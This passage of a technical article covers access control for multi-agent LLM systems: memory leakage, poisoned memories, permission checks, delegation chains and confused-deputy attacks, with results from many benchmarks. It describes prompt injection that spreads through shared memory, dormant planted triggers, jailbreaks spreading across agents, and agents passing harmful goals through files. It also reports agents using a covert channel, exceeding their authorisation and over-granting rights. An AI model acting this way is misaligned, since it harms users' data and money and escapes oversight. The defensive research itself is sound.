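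An attacker who can't open a memory may be able to get its contents by asking an agent that can. Margalit and colleagues cite MEXTRA, a study in which carefully written queries alone recovered private exchanges from an agent's memory. Agents also disclose data when nobody is attacking them. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found this for users whose agents share stored data.

El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026), in *AgentLeak*, measured how often agents pass on more information than a task needs. They ran 1,000 scenarios on five older models, including GPT-4o, with one agent coordinating another. A typical scenario had 29 sensitive fields, of which the task needed three. At least one unneeded field appeared in messages between the agents in 68.8 per cent of runs, in shared memory in 46.7 per cent, and in the final output in 27.2 per cent. An audit of only the output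 would have missed a leak in 41.7 per cent of all runs.

The exact leak rates are uncertain. For runs without an attacker, El Yagoubi and colleagues report message leaks in 69.3 per cent of runs in the main experiment but only 28 to 35 per cent in tests of four agent frameworks. They attribute the difference to attacks in the main experiment, but the 69.3 per cent figure already excludes runs with an attacker. Their finding that messages leak more often than final outputs is more reliable, because it held for every model. In a smaller test, a filter that removed unneeded fields from messages and memory cut those leaks from 31.5 to 2.4 per cent of runs, while task success fell from 78.6 to 73.9 per cent.

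Newer models still leak information. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) tested eight, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, on 265 workplace scenarios designed to be solvable without any violation. When one agent held everybody's data, the models used or passed on an average of 36.8 per cent of the information that was inappropriate for the task. Giving each user a separate agent with only that user's data reduced this to 19.0 per cent, but the agents also gathered fewer of the facts they needed. Even in the best configuration, 79.6 per cent of runs either leaked something or missed a required fact.

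Adding shared memory helped the agents find those facts but also increased exposure. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the share of restricted information that reached an unauthorised user rose from 14.9–28.0 per cent to 35.6–50.0 per cent, depending on the privacy instructions. Every agent could read and write the whole shared store, so access groups could have blocked some of this exposure, but they would not have stopped an agent from including the same information in a message.

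The kind of information mattered too. Working alone, GPT-5.6 Sol passed on 0.2 per cent of personal details unrelated to the task, but 35.7 per cent of private details attached to a fact needed for the task, such as the medical reason for an absence. Violations fell substantially when Gupta and colleagues supplied the needed fact in a clean form and marked which details were private. A designer can do some of this in advance by storing "unavailable from 10 to 11" separately from the reason. However, restricting memory can make models less useful. Models tested on *GateMem* (2026), a benchmark with 2,218 checkpoints, had trouble being useful, respecting access limits and honouring deletion requests at the same time.

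### Poisoned memories

The permissions that spread private data can also spread an attacker's instructions. Suppose the travel agent gains permission to read the search agent's history, which contains an instruction from a malicious web page. The travel agent may copy the instruction into its own history, which the payments agent and the mail agent can read, so one new permission has exposed three agents to the web page. Before granting a permission, an administrator should therefore check both what the reading agent could learn and which agents could pick up something harmful from it.

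*Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026) describes attacks that plant text in an agent's session, memory or reusable skills, where it stays inactive until a later, harmless request activates it. Agents that resisted most attacks within a single interaction were still vulnerable to these, and reusable skills were the weakest point overall. A low attack success rate in a one-session test is therefore poor evidence that a shared memory is safe.

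*MemSecBench* (2026) divides such an attack into stages. The memory accepts and keeps the malicious text, a later search returns it, the agent bases an action on it, and an external record shows the resulting disclosure. Restricting write access may stop the attack at the start, and restricting read access may keep the text from reaching a powerful agent. Neither restriction helps if the attacker deceives an agent that has write access and a trusted agent is allowed to read the result. The benchmark also tests whether a repair removes the malicious text without losing legitimate memories.

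The survey of memory security cites a simulation in which a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to ignore its safety rules, spread among up to a million agents through randomly paired chats. It also describes agents that stored their harmful goals for later agents to pursue. When the researchers disabled the memory interface, some agents passed the goals on through shared files instead. The administrator's list of resources therefore has to include ordinary files, even if the agents have a separate system for memory.

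## Checking every request and denying by default

A privilege group protects a resource only when code uses it to refuse requests. That code must run outside the model and on the only route to the resource, or agents will eventually bypass it. Developers often write the permissions into the agent's instructions instead, for example "you are the search agent; never read the payments agent's history". Several benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 measured how well models follow such rules.

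### Permission rules written in a prompt

*Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) tested three models on 200 tasks designed to get them to choose a forbidden tool from a list of 71 to 182. In one task, someone claiming to be the chief financial officer told an analytics agent to override the access controls and issue a refund. Without guidance, the models chose a forbidden tool in 48.5 to 68.5 per cent of tasks. When the prompt named the permitted tools and prohibited all others, the rate fell to 4.0 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B, 11.5 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 37.0 per cent for Qwen 2.5 7B. These are small models, and the test forced them to pick a tool, which probably raised the rates. The rate was necessarily zero when a proxy removed the forbidden tools from the list before the model received it.

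In *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025) asked models to write database queries only for users whose role allowed them to see the data. The models became less reliable as the policies grew longer and more complex, whether the researchers prompted them, fine-tuned them or had a second model check the query. The paper also cites OrgAccess, an earlier benchmark of company permissions, on which even GPT-4.1 struggled when several rules interacted. To grade the answers, the researchers used an ordinary program that compared the tables and columns each query needed with those the role could see. That program is an access check that a developer could run instead of asking the model.

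Larger models also carry out some unauthorised requests and fail to complete some authorised ones. *SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 135 pairs of scenarios. The scenarios in each pair differed in a single fact about permission, so that the model should carry out the request in one and refuse it in the other. Without that fact, models got both scenarios right in 5.8 per cent of pairs. With labels showing who wrote each document and a list of what the user could do, they got both right in 49.3 per cent. Given this information, they refused 86 per cent of unauthorised requests but failed to complete 37 per cent of authorised ones, sometimes because the data merely looked sensitive. When a false label or permission was planted in a document, models followed it in 25 of 300 runs.

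Siu and colleagues also calculated that if code outside the model blocked every unauthorised call, the share of pairs with both halves right would rise only to 62.9 per cent. Blocking calls doesn't make an overcautious model carry out authorised requests. None of the four related open-source agent systems they audited checked tool calls against the user's permissions.

An agent may also have to find out what the rule is. In Zhao and Lin's *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), the rules and the deciding facts were in company records that the model had to look up. The best model, GPT 6.2 Astra, handled both versions of a task correctly in 59.8 per cent of cases. Across all 11 model configurations, 78.3 per cent of violations were reads of protected records before the model had found out whether it was allowed to read them. Gemini 4 Neon never went on to take a forbidden action, but on the tasks that restricted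 reading, it opened the protected record in 81.7 per cent of the cases where it should not have.

A short checklist of what to verify raised success on 12 such tasks to at least 97 per cent for all four models tested. This is the best evidence for prompting, and it suggests that models can apply a rule once it is pointed out to them. However, someone has to write a suitable checklist for each task, and the tests included no injected instructions.

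More reasoning doesn't seem to keep agents within what the user has authorised. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran four models on 286 tasks, for a total of 6,864 runs. The agents exceeded their authorisation in 19.2 per cent of runs, with little difference between low reasoning effort (19.3 per cent) and high effort (19.1 per cent). They did so more often under ordinary pressures (23.5 per cent) than under malicious instructions (17.6 per cent), so a system needs an access check even if nobody attacks it.

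### One request, step by step

Suppose the mail agent asks to read record 7 in the travel agent's history. The code that handles the request should take these steps in order:

| Step | In this example | Typical failure | How the failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Establish who is asking | The mail agent | The code trusts an identifier that the agent supplied | The log shows requests from an agent that was not running |
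| 2. Find the target and operation | Record 7, owned by the travel agent; read | The record has a second name that the rules don't cover | The same request fails under one name and succeeds under the other |
| 3. Look up the right | The mail agent may read this history | The code looks up the wrong entry, as AIOS's printed `check_access` does | Agents lose access they need, or gain access nobody granted |
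| 4. Decide | Allow | A missing entry or an error counts as permission | Requests still succeed when the permission store is down |
| 5. Log the decision | Agent, target, operation, "allowed" | The code logs only some decisions | Data changes without a matching log record |
| 6. Execute | Return record 7 | The code executes something other than what it checked | The result doesn't match the logged request |

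The code must decide whether to allow a request before it fetches the record. If it fetches first, the contents may remain in a cache or an error message even when it denies the request. The models in Zhao and Lin's tests made this mistake.

The system logs each action before executing it so that a crash between the two steps can't leave an executed action unrecorded. After such a crash, the log contains an action that may not have happened, which an investigator can look into. A second entry can record the result.

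Failures at the last step are common in real products. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examined 17 security advisories for three agent products. In 12 of them, the approval did not cover what the agent executed, even though nothing had changed between approval and execution. The check must therefore use the request's final arguments, and the code must execute exactly those arguments.

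### Identity binding

Identity binding means that the system, not the agent, supplies the requester's identity. The code in the intermediate revision of the AIOS paper shows what can happen without it. The function `mem_read(aid, rid)` takes an agent's number and a record's number, and returns that record from the agent's memory. It never calls `check_access`. If agents can choose the arguments, the search agent can call `mem_read(1, 7)` and receive record 7 of the travel agent's history.

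Adding a call to `check_access` would not be enough, because that function needs both a requester and a target, and `mem_read` takes only one agent number, `aid`. Code that Mei and colleagues did not show might replace `aid` with the caller's real number, but then an agent could read only its own memory through this function, and privilege groups would have no effect there. The storage calls also take an agent's number as an argument, so they have the same problem.

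The paper's table of system calls also contains `set_id`, which takes an agent's number. The appendix doesn't show its code or who may call it. If an agent can use it to change its own number, the search agent can take the payments agent's number, 2, and even a correct access check will allow its requests.

A safer function keeps the requester and the owner separate:

```
def read_record(call, owner, record):
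    requester = call.agent_id      # set by the system, not the agent
    try:
        allowed = has_right(requester, owner, record, "read")
    except Exception:
        allowed = False            # a failed check is a refusal
    write_log(requester, owner, record, "read", allowed)
    if allowed is not True:
        raise PermissionError
    return fetch(owner, record)
```

The agent still chooses `owner` and `record`, since it has to state what it wants. It has no influence over `requester`.

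How the system fills in that value depends on where the agents run. On a single machine, the operating system can report which process opened a local connection, and the kernel can keep a table of which agent runs in which process. This works only if each agent has its own process. Between machines, systems usually rely on certificates and signed tokens. In Uppala's proxy, each agent carries a signed token that contains its role, and the proxy verifies the signature before it looks up any permissions. An attacker who stole the signing key could impersonate any agent.

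Attackers can steal tokens too, so a token should be kept in the code around the model, never in the prompt or the interaction history, where another agent might read it. Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, also advises recording the person, the agent and the running program separately in every authorisation log. If all four travel agents use one service account, the log can show that the card was charged but not which agent charged it.

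### Routes that miss the check

Agent OS Kernel, a software layer between agents and their tools, sends every tool call through one function, `kernel.submit()`. The definition of a tool contains no code that could run it, so a developer can't forget to add the check to a new tool. The software blocks any action that its policy file doesn't expressly allow, and writes one log record for each decision. This is a good arrangement for tools. But the same data is often available by other routes:

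- Direct file paths. AIOS's printed storage code puts record 7 of agent 1 in a file called `1_7.dat`. An agent with a general file tool could guess the name and open the file.
- Shared vector indexes. AIOS gives the record's vector collection the equally predictable name `1_7`, and the printed search function searches whichever collection the caller names.
- Caches. Suppose the payments agent asks what the hotel cost, and the system saves the answer under the wording of the question. If the search agent asks the same question, it gets the saved answer. AIOS's printed context manager similarly returns interrupted model output to any caller that has the right context number.
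- Tool credentials. An agent that finds the card service's key in a configuration file can contact the service directly. Bhushan recommends that a separate gateway hold the keys and add a short-lived credential only after the request has passed the check.
- Unplanned message channels. Two agents can communicate through anything that one can write and the other can read, such as a temporary folder or a calendar entry.

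A shared message channel is easy to overlook. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents had shared one during an OpenAI evaluation in July.

If a system leaves a route open, an agent can use it without breaking through any safeguard. Bhushan describes a cybersecurity exercise that the UK AI Security Institute ran 122 times. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, including an attempt to add malicious code to a public project. The sandbox worked as designed, but it gave the agents more access than their task required.

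Default deny should therefore apply to the routes an agent could use to reach a resource, as well as to entries in a permission table. The administrator can start each agent under its own operating-system account with no network connection, shared folders or stored keys, then add only what its task needs. The operating system will then block the search agent from opening `1_7.dat`, even if the agent guesses the file's name.

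A system may also need to check permissions both when an agent asks which tools are available and when it calls one. Uppala's proxy does this by hiding forbidden tools from the list and checking again at the call. The second check matters because injected text can give the agent the name of a tool that was never on its list.

### Errors and stale permissions

A check fails closed if an error leads to a refusal, and fails open if the request goes ahead anyway. AIOS's printed `check_access` raises an error when the requester has no entry. This is safe if the error stops the request, but if a developer has added a handler that notes the error and carries on, the agent gets the data. The safer function above treats a lookup error as a refusal, and stops before fetching anything if there is an error in writing the log.

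The user confirmation function printed in the AIOS paper partly follows this principle, since it treats any answer other than "yes" as a refusal. But the prompt is just "Confirm? (yes/no)", without the operation or the agent requesting it, so a user who answers "yes" may not know what they are approving.

When a system fails closed, an outage in the permission store stops every agent that depends on it. Designers can reduce this problem by keeping a local copy of the permissions, but the copy may be out of date. Even without a local copy, an agent can act on an old approval. For example, if the system checks only at the beginning, a hotel payment that the user approved will go through even if the user withdraws the approval while the payments agent is preparing the request. In five of the 17 advisories that Santos-Grueiro examined, an approval remained in effect after the facts it depended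 on had changed.

His remedy is to check again in the same indivisible operation that makes the change, so nothing can happen between the check and the change. If one service holds the approvals and another holds the data, the approval service issues a single-use reservation that expires and covers only that exact action. The data service uses up the reservation as it writes the data. If any of the required evidence is missing, the write doesn't happen.

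A single approval must also satisfy every condition, as Santos-Grueiro requires. Suppose a booking is now at version 8. The user has withdrawn the approval for that version, but an approval for version 7 is still valid. If a program checks separately for a valid approval and for the current version number, both checks can pass even though no valid approval covers version 8.

He tested the approach with coding agents that were about to publish their work when their approval was withdrawn. A service that checked only whether the files had changed accepted all 12 unauthorised publications. The protected service accepted none, and in 11 of the 12 cases the agent then published to a test site where it had separate permission. Rechecking can't undo a read, because the agent already has the information.

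### The cost in time

Checking every request adds little delay in the available measurements, so speed is a poor reason to leave the check to the model. Uppala's proxy took a median of 1.5 milliseconds to list the permitted tools, nearly all of it spent on a database query, and 99 per cent of requests took 4.4 milliseconds or less. A model call typically takes between half a second and 30 seconds, so the median check would add at most about 0.3 per cent. Santos-Grueiro's monitor took 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds longer than a simpler direct check. Uppala measured a single machine without network delays or heavy load, and a busy system with a distant permission store would be slower.

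### A test for four agents

The matrix below gives the expected answer to each request for the four agents, three resources and two operations. The booking record is a file that belongs to the payments agent and contains only the hotel price.

| Agent | Travel history: read | Travel history: write | Payments history: read | Payments history: write | Booking record: read | Booking record: write |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
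| Travel | allow | allow | refuse | refuse | allow | refuse |
| Payments | allow | refuse | allow | allow | allow | allow |
| Search | refuse | refuse | refuse | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| Mail | allow | refuse | refuse | refuse | refuse | refuse |

Nine of the 24 answers are "allow" and 15 are "refuse". A demonstration in which the agents complete their tasks tests only "allow" answers.

Even if `check_access` were corrected and every request passed through it, AIOS's groups would still wrongly allow five kinds of access, because they don't distinguish between resources or between reading and writing. The travel agent could write to the booking record and both read and write the payments agent's history. The payments agent and the mail agent could each write to the travel agent's history.

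The tester should send the 24 requests by every route that leads to the data, from each agent's own process. With an ordinary system call, a direct file path, a vector search and a cache, that makes 96 requests. Some further tests cover the failures described above:

- The search agent sends a request with the payments agent's number in it. The system should ignore the number or refuse the request.
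- The tester switches off the permission store. All 24 answers should become "refuse".
- The tester makes the log unwritable. No request should go ahead.
- An unknown agent makes a request, or a known agent asks for an unknown resource or operation. The system should refuse.
- The tester withdraws the payments agent's right to write to the booking record after the check but before the write. The record should not change.

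For each refusal, the tester should check the data as well as the reply, since a system can return an error message after changing the file. The matrix also has to grow with the system. A fourth resource would add eight cells, and a fifth agent would add six.

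## Changing permissions without letting agents raise their own

A system that answers all 96 requests in that test correctly could still expose the payments agent's history if the search agent can edit the permissions first, as AIOS's `add_privilege` might allow. Anyone who may edit the permission map can effectively give themselves every right in it, which makes the map the most valuable resource on the system. It therefore needs its own access check, with a list of who may change which entries.

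### Four ways to change permissions

The simplest choice is to fix all permissions at installation. Injected text then can't raise an agent's rights, because no running program can change them, and the administrator has to test the permissions only once. But a task that nobody foresaw will fail, so developers probably grant too much at the start. For a comparison from cloud computing, *Permissions on the Loose* (2026) examined 789 serverless applications, which run on a cloud provider's machines only when called. On average, they had 683 permissions each and needed 2.4. The median application had nine and needed one.

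An administrator who can change permissions later can grant fewer at the start and ask what each new one is for. The risk is that permissions slowly build up. *How to Manage Privilege Drift in Multi-Agent Systems* (Wagner, 2026) repeats an invented example of an agent that writes quarterly audits. The agent starts with permission to read two sets of accounts and write a summary. Over three months, its developers also let it read staff pay, use a tax-filing service and send email. Each addition has a good reason, but together they let the agent email everyone's salary to an outsider. An administrator should therefore review all of an agent's permissions whenever one changes.

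The third choice is to let the agent that owns the data grant access to it. This is quick, and the payments agent can identify the record that holds the hotel price better than an administrator can. But injected text may cause it to share that record with the wrong agent.

Finally, the system can grant rights automatically for one task and remove them afterwards. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CreepScope*, measured how much the removal matters. At each step of a task they counted the rights that the agent could use but didn't need at that step, then added up the counts. Suppose an agent reads a file, changes a setting and sends a message, and each step needs one right:

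- If the agent holds all three rights throughout, it has two unneeded rights at every step, for a total of 6.
- If the system grants each right when the agent first needs it but never removes any, the total is 0 + 1 + 2 = 3.
- If each right expires at the end of its step, the total is 0.

Over 12 longer workflows, the averages for these three arrangements were 26, 13 and 0. Granting rights later halved the exposure, but only expiry removed the rights left over after their last use. Yu and colleagues also gave a small model, Qwen2 7B, an email task with an injected instruction to send a second message. The message went out in all nine runs in which the agent kept its rights, and in none of the three in which they expired. The agent finished its legitimate work every time. However, the researchers had specified in advance which right each step needed. A real system would have to infer this,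 and might refuse a right the agent needed.

Agents can also accumulate rights without anyone editing a permission. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined eight coding agents in *When Consent Outlives Context* and found that four turn a user's approval into a rule that allows later actions without asking the user again. In OpenCode the rule matches only the exact command, while in Goose it matches the name of the tool.

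In a reasonable design, the installer sets a ceiling on each agent's rights, the system grants temporary rights below it, and only an administrator can raise the ceiling. Letting agents grant access to one another is the hardest part to make safe, because the administrator has to consider every series of grants the agents might make.

### Whether a program can predict a leak

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, asked whether a program could check all those possible grants. They described a system as an access matrix with a fixed list of commands that change it. A command tests whether certain rights are present, then performs one or more simple operations. These can enter or delete a right, or create or destroy a subject or an object. For example, this command lets a file's owner share it:

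```
command confer_read(owner, friend, file)
    if own in (owner, file)
    then enter read into (friend, file)
```

A right leaks if some series of commands can add it to a matrix cell that did not already contain it. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved that no algorithm can decide, for every system of this kind and every starting matrix, whether a given right can leak.

The proof shows how a permission system can simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. A row of subjects serves as the tape. Each subject's rights over itself record the symbol in one cell, and an extra right marks the machine's position and state. Each command carries out one move of the machine, creating a new subject when the machine needs more tape. The right that represents the final state leaks exactly when the machine reaches that state.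 An algorithm that could predict every leak could therefore decide, for every Turing machine, whether it ever reaches its final state, and no algorithm can do that.

Restricted sets of commands are easier to check. Harrison and colleagues gave an algorithm for systems in which each command performs a single operation. Tripunitara and Li's *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited* later corrected an error in the proof for this case. Such systems are too limited for most uses, since even creating a file takes one operation to create it and another to record its owner. If commands can't create anything, the question is also decidable, although the answer may take impractically long. If rights can be added but never removed, the question is still undecidable, according to Purdue University's *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*.

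The theorem doesn't rule out letting owners grant access. In *On Safety in Discretionary Access Control*, Li and Tripunitara call the contrary belief a myth and give an algorithm for the Graham-Denning scheme, an early and fairly general set of rules for owners' grants. The algorithm's running time grows with the cube of the input size, so it takes about eight times as long when the input doubles.

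A designer who wants agents to grant access should therefore start with rules that someone knows how to check. If the set of agents and resources is fixed and the rules only test whether rights are present, a short program can do the check. It ignores removals and applies every grant the rules allow until no new rights appear. The final matrix contains every right that any agent could obtain, and possibly some that none could. If agents can start new agents without limit, the program may never finish.

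### Three permitted grants and an unwanted right

In the Graham-Denning scheme, an asterisk on a right means that its holder may pass the right on, with or without the asterisk. Suppose the four travel agents follow this rule, and the payments agent owns its history:

| Step | Grant of access to the payments agent's history | Reason | Why the rules allow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Payments agent gives travel agent read* | The itinerary needs the hotel price | The payments agent owns the history |
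| 2 | Travel agent gives mail agent read* | The user wants a receipt by email | The travel agent holds read* |
| 3 | Mail agent gives search agent read | The receipt has an unfamiliar company name | The mail agent holds read* |

The search agent can now read the payments agent's entire history, even though the payments agent approved only the first grant. If the payments agent had left off the asterisk, the system would have refused the second grant, but the travel agent could still have copied the contents into a message.

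The chain is also awkward to undo. If the payments agent deletes the travel agent's right, the mail agent and the search agent keep theirs.

Running the short program beforehand would have found this chain. The administrator may want the program to assume that certain agents will not misuse their rights. Harrison and colleagues suggested deleting such trusted subjects from the matrix before the check. Li and Tripunitara consider this a mistake, because others can use a trusted subject as an intermediary. The program should keep a trusted agent in the matrix and leave out only the changes that the agent itself would start. An agent that reads text from strangers should probably not count as trusted.

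### Delegation rules

Delegation rules prevent such chains by tying every grant to the one it came from. Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, state them exactly. A grant names its holder and a purpose. It also lists the kinds of data the holder may carry (L), the operations it may perform (O) and the destinations it may send data to (S), and sets a remaining depth d. A parent grant p can produce a child grant c only if p is still active, its depth is above zero, the child's purpose falls within the parent's, and

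L(c) ⊆ L(p), O(c) ⊆ O(p), S(c) ⊆ S(p) and d(c) < d(p).

If the payments agent had given the travel agent a grant of depth 1, the travel agent could have given the mail agent a grant of depth 0, which the mail agent could not have passed on. Withdrawing the travel agent's grant would also have disabled the mail agent's, because the system refuses any action whose grant has an inactive ancestor.

Tran-Truong and colleagues tested their system with 45 attacks that used injected text. Two open models attempted the attacker's action in 42 and 44 of them, and the check blocked every attempt. In a separate study with longer conversations, leakage fell from 84.4 to 20 per cent while the agents completed all their tasks. The researchers also proved that if a grant allows a destination outsiders can observe, a check that ignores the content and amount of the data can't prevent a leak there.

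*DelegateGuard* has no expiry times. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed architecture, requires a child grant to end no later than its parent. It also limits the total that an agent can hand out. Suppose the travel agent may spend $500 and gives two sub-agents $300 each. Each grant is within the limit, but together they come to $600, so the system has to compare their sum with what the travel agent has left. *AGENTCAP* (2026) adds rules about which types of agent may delegate to which. An administrator could use these to forbid any grant to an agent that browses the web.

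All these rules need a way to tell whether one right is narrower than another. "Read booking 123" is narrower than "read all bookings", but a program needs a definition of "narrower" for every kind of resource, such as the one AC4A's resource trees provide. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) concludes that, in general, the ordering of rights remains specific to each domain.

Withdrawing permissions is also difficult. A disconnected agent may not learn for some time that it has lost a right, so *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* sets a maximum for this delay and recommends short-lived grants for dangerous operations. *Always-On Agents*, a June 2026 survey, describes withdrawing part of a delegated right as largely unaddressed. *DelegateGuard*, which appeared in October, can withdraw only an entire grant. A user who wanted to stop flight payments but keep hotel payments would have to cancel the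 grant and issue a narrower one.

### Collusion

Delegation rules don't stop two agents from combining their rights, as the colluding Android apps did. If the mail agent sends the search agent a password from an email, the search agent can send it to a website. Checking grants won't reveal the problem because no permission has changed.

To find such combinations, the administrator can list pairs of rights that are dangerous together, then treat all agents that can exchange data as one agent with all their rights. The four travel agents can all message each other, so they count as one agent with every right in the matrix. Separate privilege groups don't prevent dangerous combinations until the system also restricts messages. Blocking messages from the mail agent to the search agent wouldn't be enough, because the travel agent could relay them. The system could instead let the search agent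 accept only a place and a range of dates, which leaves little room for a password.

*Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model* (Snyder, 1980) shows how to calculate the smallest number of subjects that must act for a right to reach a given party. In this model, subjects can take rights from others, grant rights to others, create new subjects or objects, and remove rights. In the chain above, three agents had to act. *Conspiracy and Information Flow in the Take-Grant Protection Model* (Bishop, 1996) extends the count to information, which can reach a party that has no right to read its source. A higher count normally means more work for an attacker, but it is less reassuring when the agents are language models, because one malicious email forwarded from agent to agent may influence all of them.

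### *Delegation Without Trust*

Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, examined whether common agent software enforces delegation limits. They assume that an attacker may control everything a model writes, but that the identity system and the code that enforces permissions work correctly. An agent should then still be unable to exceed the authority that someone gave it. They consider four threats:

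- An attacker uses injected text to turn an agent into a confused deputy.
- An attacker steals a credential and uses it from somewhere else.
- Injected text gets an agent to acquire or use permissions that its task doesn't require.
- An attacker takes over a sub-agent whose rights are broader than its task.

They derived eight requirements from these threats. They then checked three frameworks for building agents (LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen) and the authorisation rules of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. They ran a LangGraph program with a scripted agent in place of a model, inspected the code that executes tools in CrewAI and AutoGen, and read the July 2026 MCP specification.

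With their default settings, the three frameworks met none of the requirements and were vulnerable to all four threats. Developers can add protections themselves, and none of the frameworks claims to be an authorisation system. Mellafe Zuvic separately found that LangGraph doesn't check each tool call by default. MCP did better, mainly because each of its tokens works only with a named server, which limits the use of a stolen one. But the paper rates MCP twice, once beside the frameworks and once beside other standards, and the ratings disagree on three requirements:

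| Requirement | MCP beside the frameworks | MCP beside other standards |
|---|---|---|
| Trace every delegated right to a human's grant | partial | partial |
| Only narrow rights at each delegation | absent | absent |
| Tie each credential to one running program | partial | partial |
| Issue short-lived credentials | provided | provided |
| Replace keys automatically | partial | absent |
| Make withdrawals take effect promptly | partial | absent |
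| Keep a complete log that reveals tampering | absent | partial |
| Decide outside the model | partial | partial |

Actual MCP servers may do worse than the specification. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a survey of 7,973 live servers in which more than 40 per cent offered tools without authentication.

None of the nine standards they compared meets all eight requirements. By their ratings, combining Biscuit and SPIFFE would meet six fully and the other two, on withdrawal and logging, partly. Biscuit is a token format that lets the holder narrow a token's rights but not widen them, and SPIFFE gives each running program an identity that others can verify.

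Dantuluri and Sundi also built a broker, in about 160 lines of Python, that sits between the agents and their tools and issues a narrower, short-lived token at each delegation. It blocked their four example attacks and 11 attempts to defeat the broker itself, and rejected 200,000 forged tokens. In 2,000 simulated scenarios, a compromised sub-agent could perform an average of 1.5 actions, compared with all 8,100 when every agent shared one unrestricted credential.

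That last comparison is less impressive than it looks, because 1.5 is just the average size of the tasks the researchers delegated. The broker also would not block every confused deputy, since a payments agent with a valid right to pay invoices could still pay the wrong one. The tests used no live model, and the researchers have not yet connected the broker to any of the frameworks. Both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product of this kind, and they have not released the broker's code. The inspection of the frameworks is the stronger part of the paper, because anyone can repeat it on the same public versions.

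### Asking the user to confirm

A system can also ask the user before it changes a permission, as AIOS is meant to do. The user knows the purpose of the task, which the permission map doesn't record. But Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the coding agent approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. In an experiment, Anthropic replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 of 1,053 paid testers (13.6 per cent) rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

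A model acting as an automatic reviewer blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Anthropic published these figures to justify making that reviewer the default, and the testers may have been less careful than usual because they were not working on their own projects. Even so, a safeguard is weak if it depends on a person carefully reviewing the fiftieth prompt of the day.

Reducing the number of prompts doesn't necessarily improve users' decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. Some decided on each action themselves, some relied on a model's review, and others set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. Those with standing rules saw an average of 10.9 prompts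 instead of 18, but blocked 20.1 percentage points fewer of the excessive actions than those who decided on each one. They had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", and when prompted, they approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went through in their group.

Poor approval prompts are part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of those reports, actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the prompt did not make the command's effect clear. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) adds that an action may not contain the information needed to judge it. For example, "let the mail agent read the travel agent's history" sounds harmless to a user who doesn't know that this history contains card details copied from the payments agent. A better prompt would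 list the data the mail agent would gain access to and state when that access expires.

A system also should not stop asking for approval just because a user has approved a series of earlier requests. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to keep working rather than growing trust. Yet Anthropic reported that, in June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created standing rules that let some shell commands run without a prompt.

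The permission prompt also has to reach a person. Agents that operate a phone's screen can press "Allow" themselves, and *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) found that their answers vary with the task and with who is asking. A request to change permissions should therefore appear where no agent can click.

User confirmation works best alongside limits that the user can't waive by accident. Anthropic reports that someone at the company asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. An automatic reviewer detected the mismatch. A limit that excluded administrative roles would have blocked the change even if the user had approved it by mistake.

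## Why group membership does not stop a confused deputy

Suppose the groups are as small as the work allows, every request goes through the access check, the system supplies the requester's identity, and no agent can raise its own rights. The payments agent can still pay a stranger's invoice that the mail agent passes on. When it calls the card-charging tool, the access check correctly allows the call because the payments agent is permitted to charge the card, and the stranger receives the money.

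*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar case. A user asks a coordinating agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, which only requires reading. One message contains a request for a payment. The coordinating agent passes the request to a finance agent without mentioning that the task was limited to reading, and the finance agent sends the payment service a valid credential. The service can confirm that the finance agent is calling but has no way to detect that a message in the inbox caused the call.

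Identity binding doesn't help, because the identity it protects is the deputy's. Compare the stranger's invoice with a hotel bill that the user did ask to pay:

| | Hotel bill | Stranger's invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Who wanted the payment | The user | The stranger |
| Who asked the payments agent | Travel agent | Mail agent |
| Agent that calls the tool | Payments agent | Payments agent |
| Resource | Card-charging tool | Card-charging tool |
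| Right answer | allow | refuse |

A group check uses only the third and fourth rows, which are identical for both payments, so any rule based on them must treat the payments the same way. The administrator can leave the payments agent on the list, which lets both payments through, or remove it, which blocks both. After his story of the compiler and the billing file, Hardy set the exercise of showing that access lists don't solve the problem, and this argument is one solution.

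### The formal condition

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* expresses the problem as a condition on permissions. Siu and colleagues write R for the set of permitted pairs, so that (a, b) ∈ R means that a may access b. A confused deputy attack occurs when an agent accesses a target at a user's request and

(user, target) ∉ R, but (agent, target) ∈ R.

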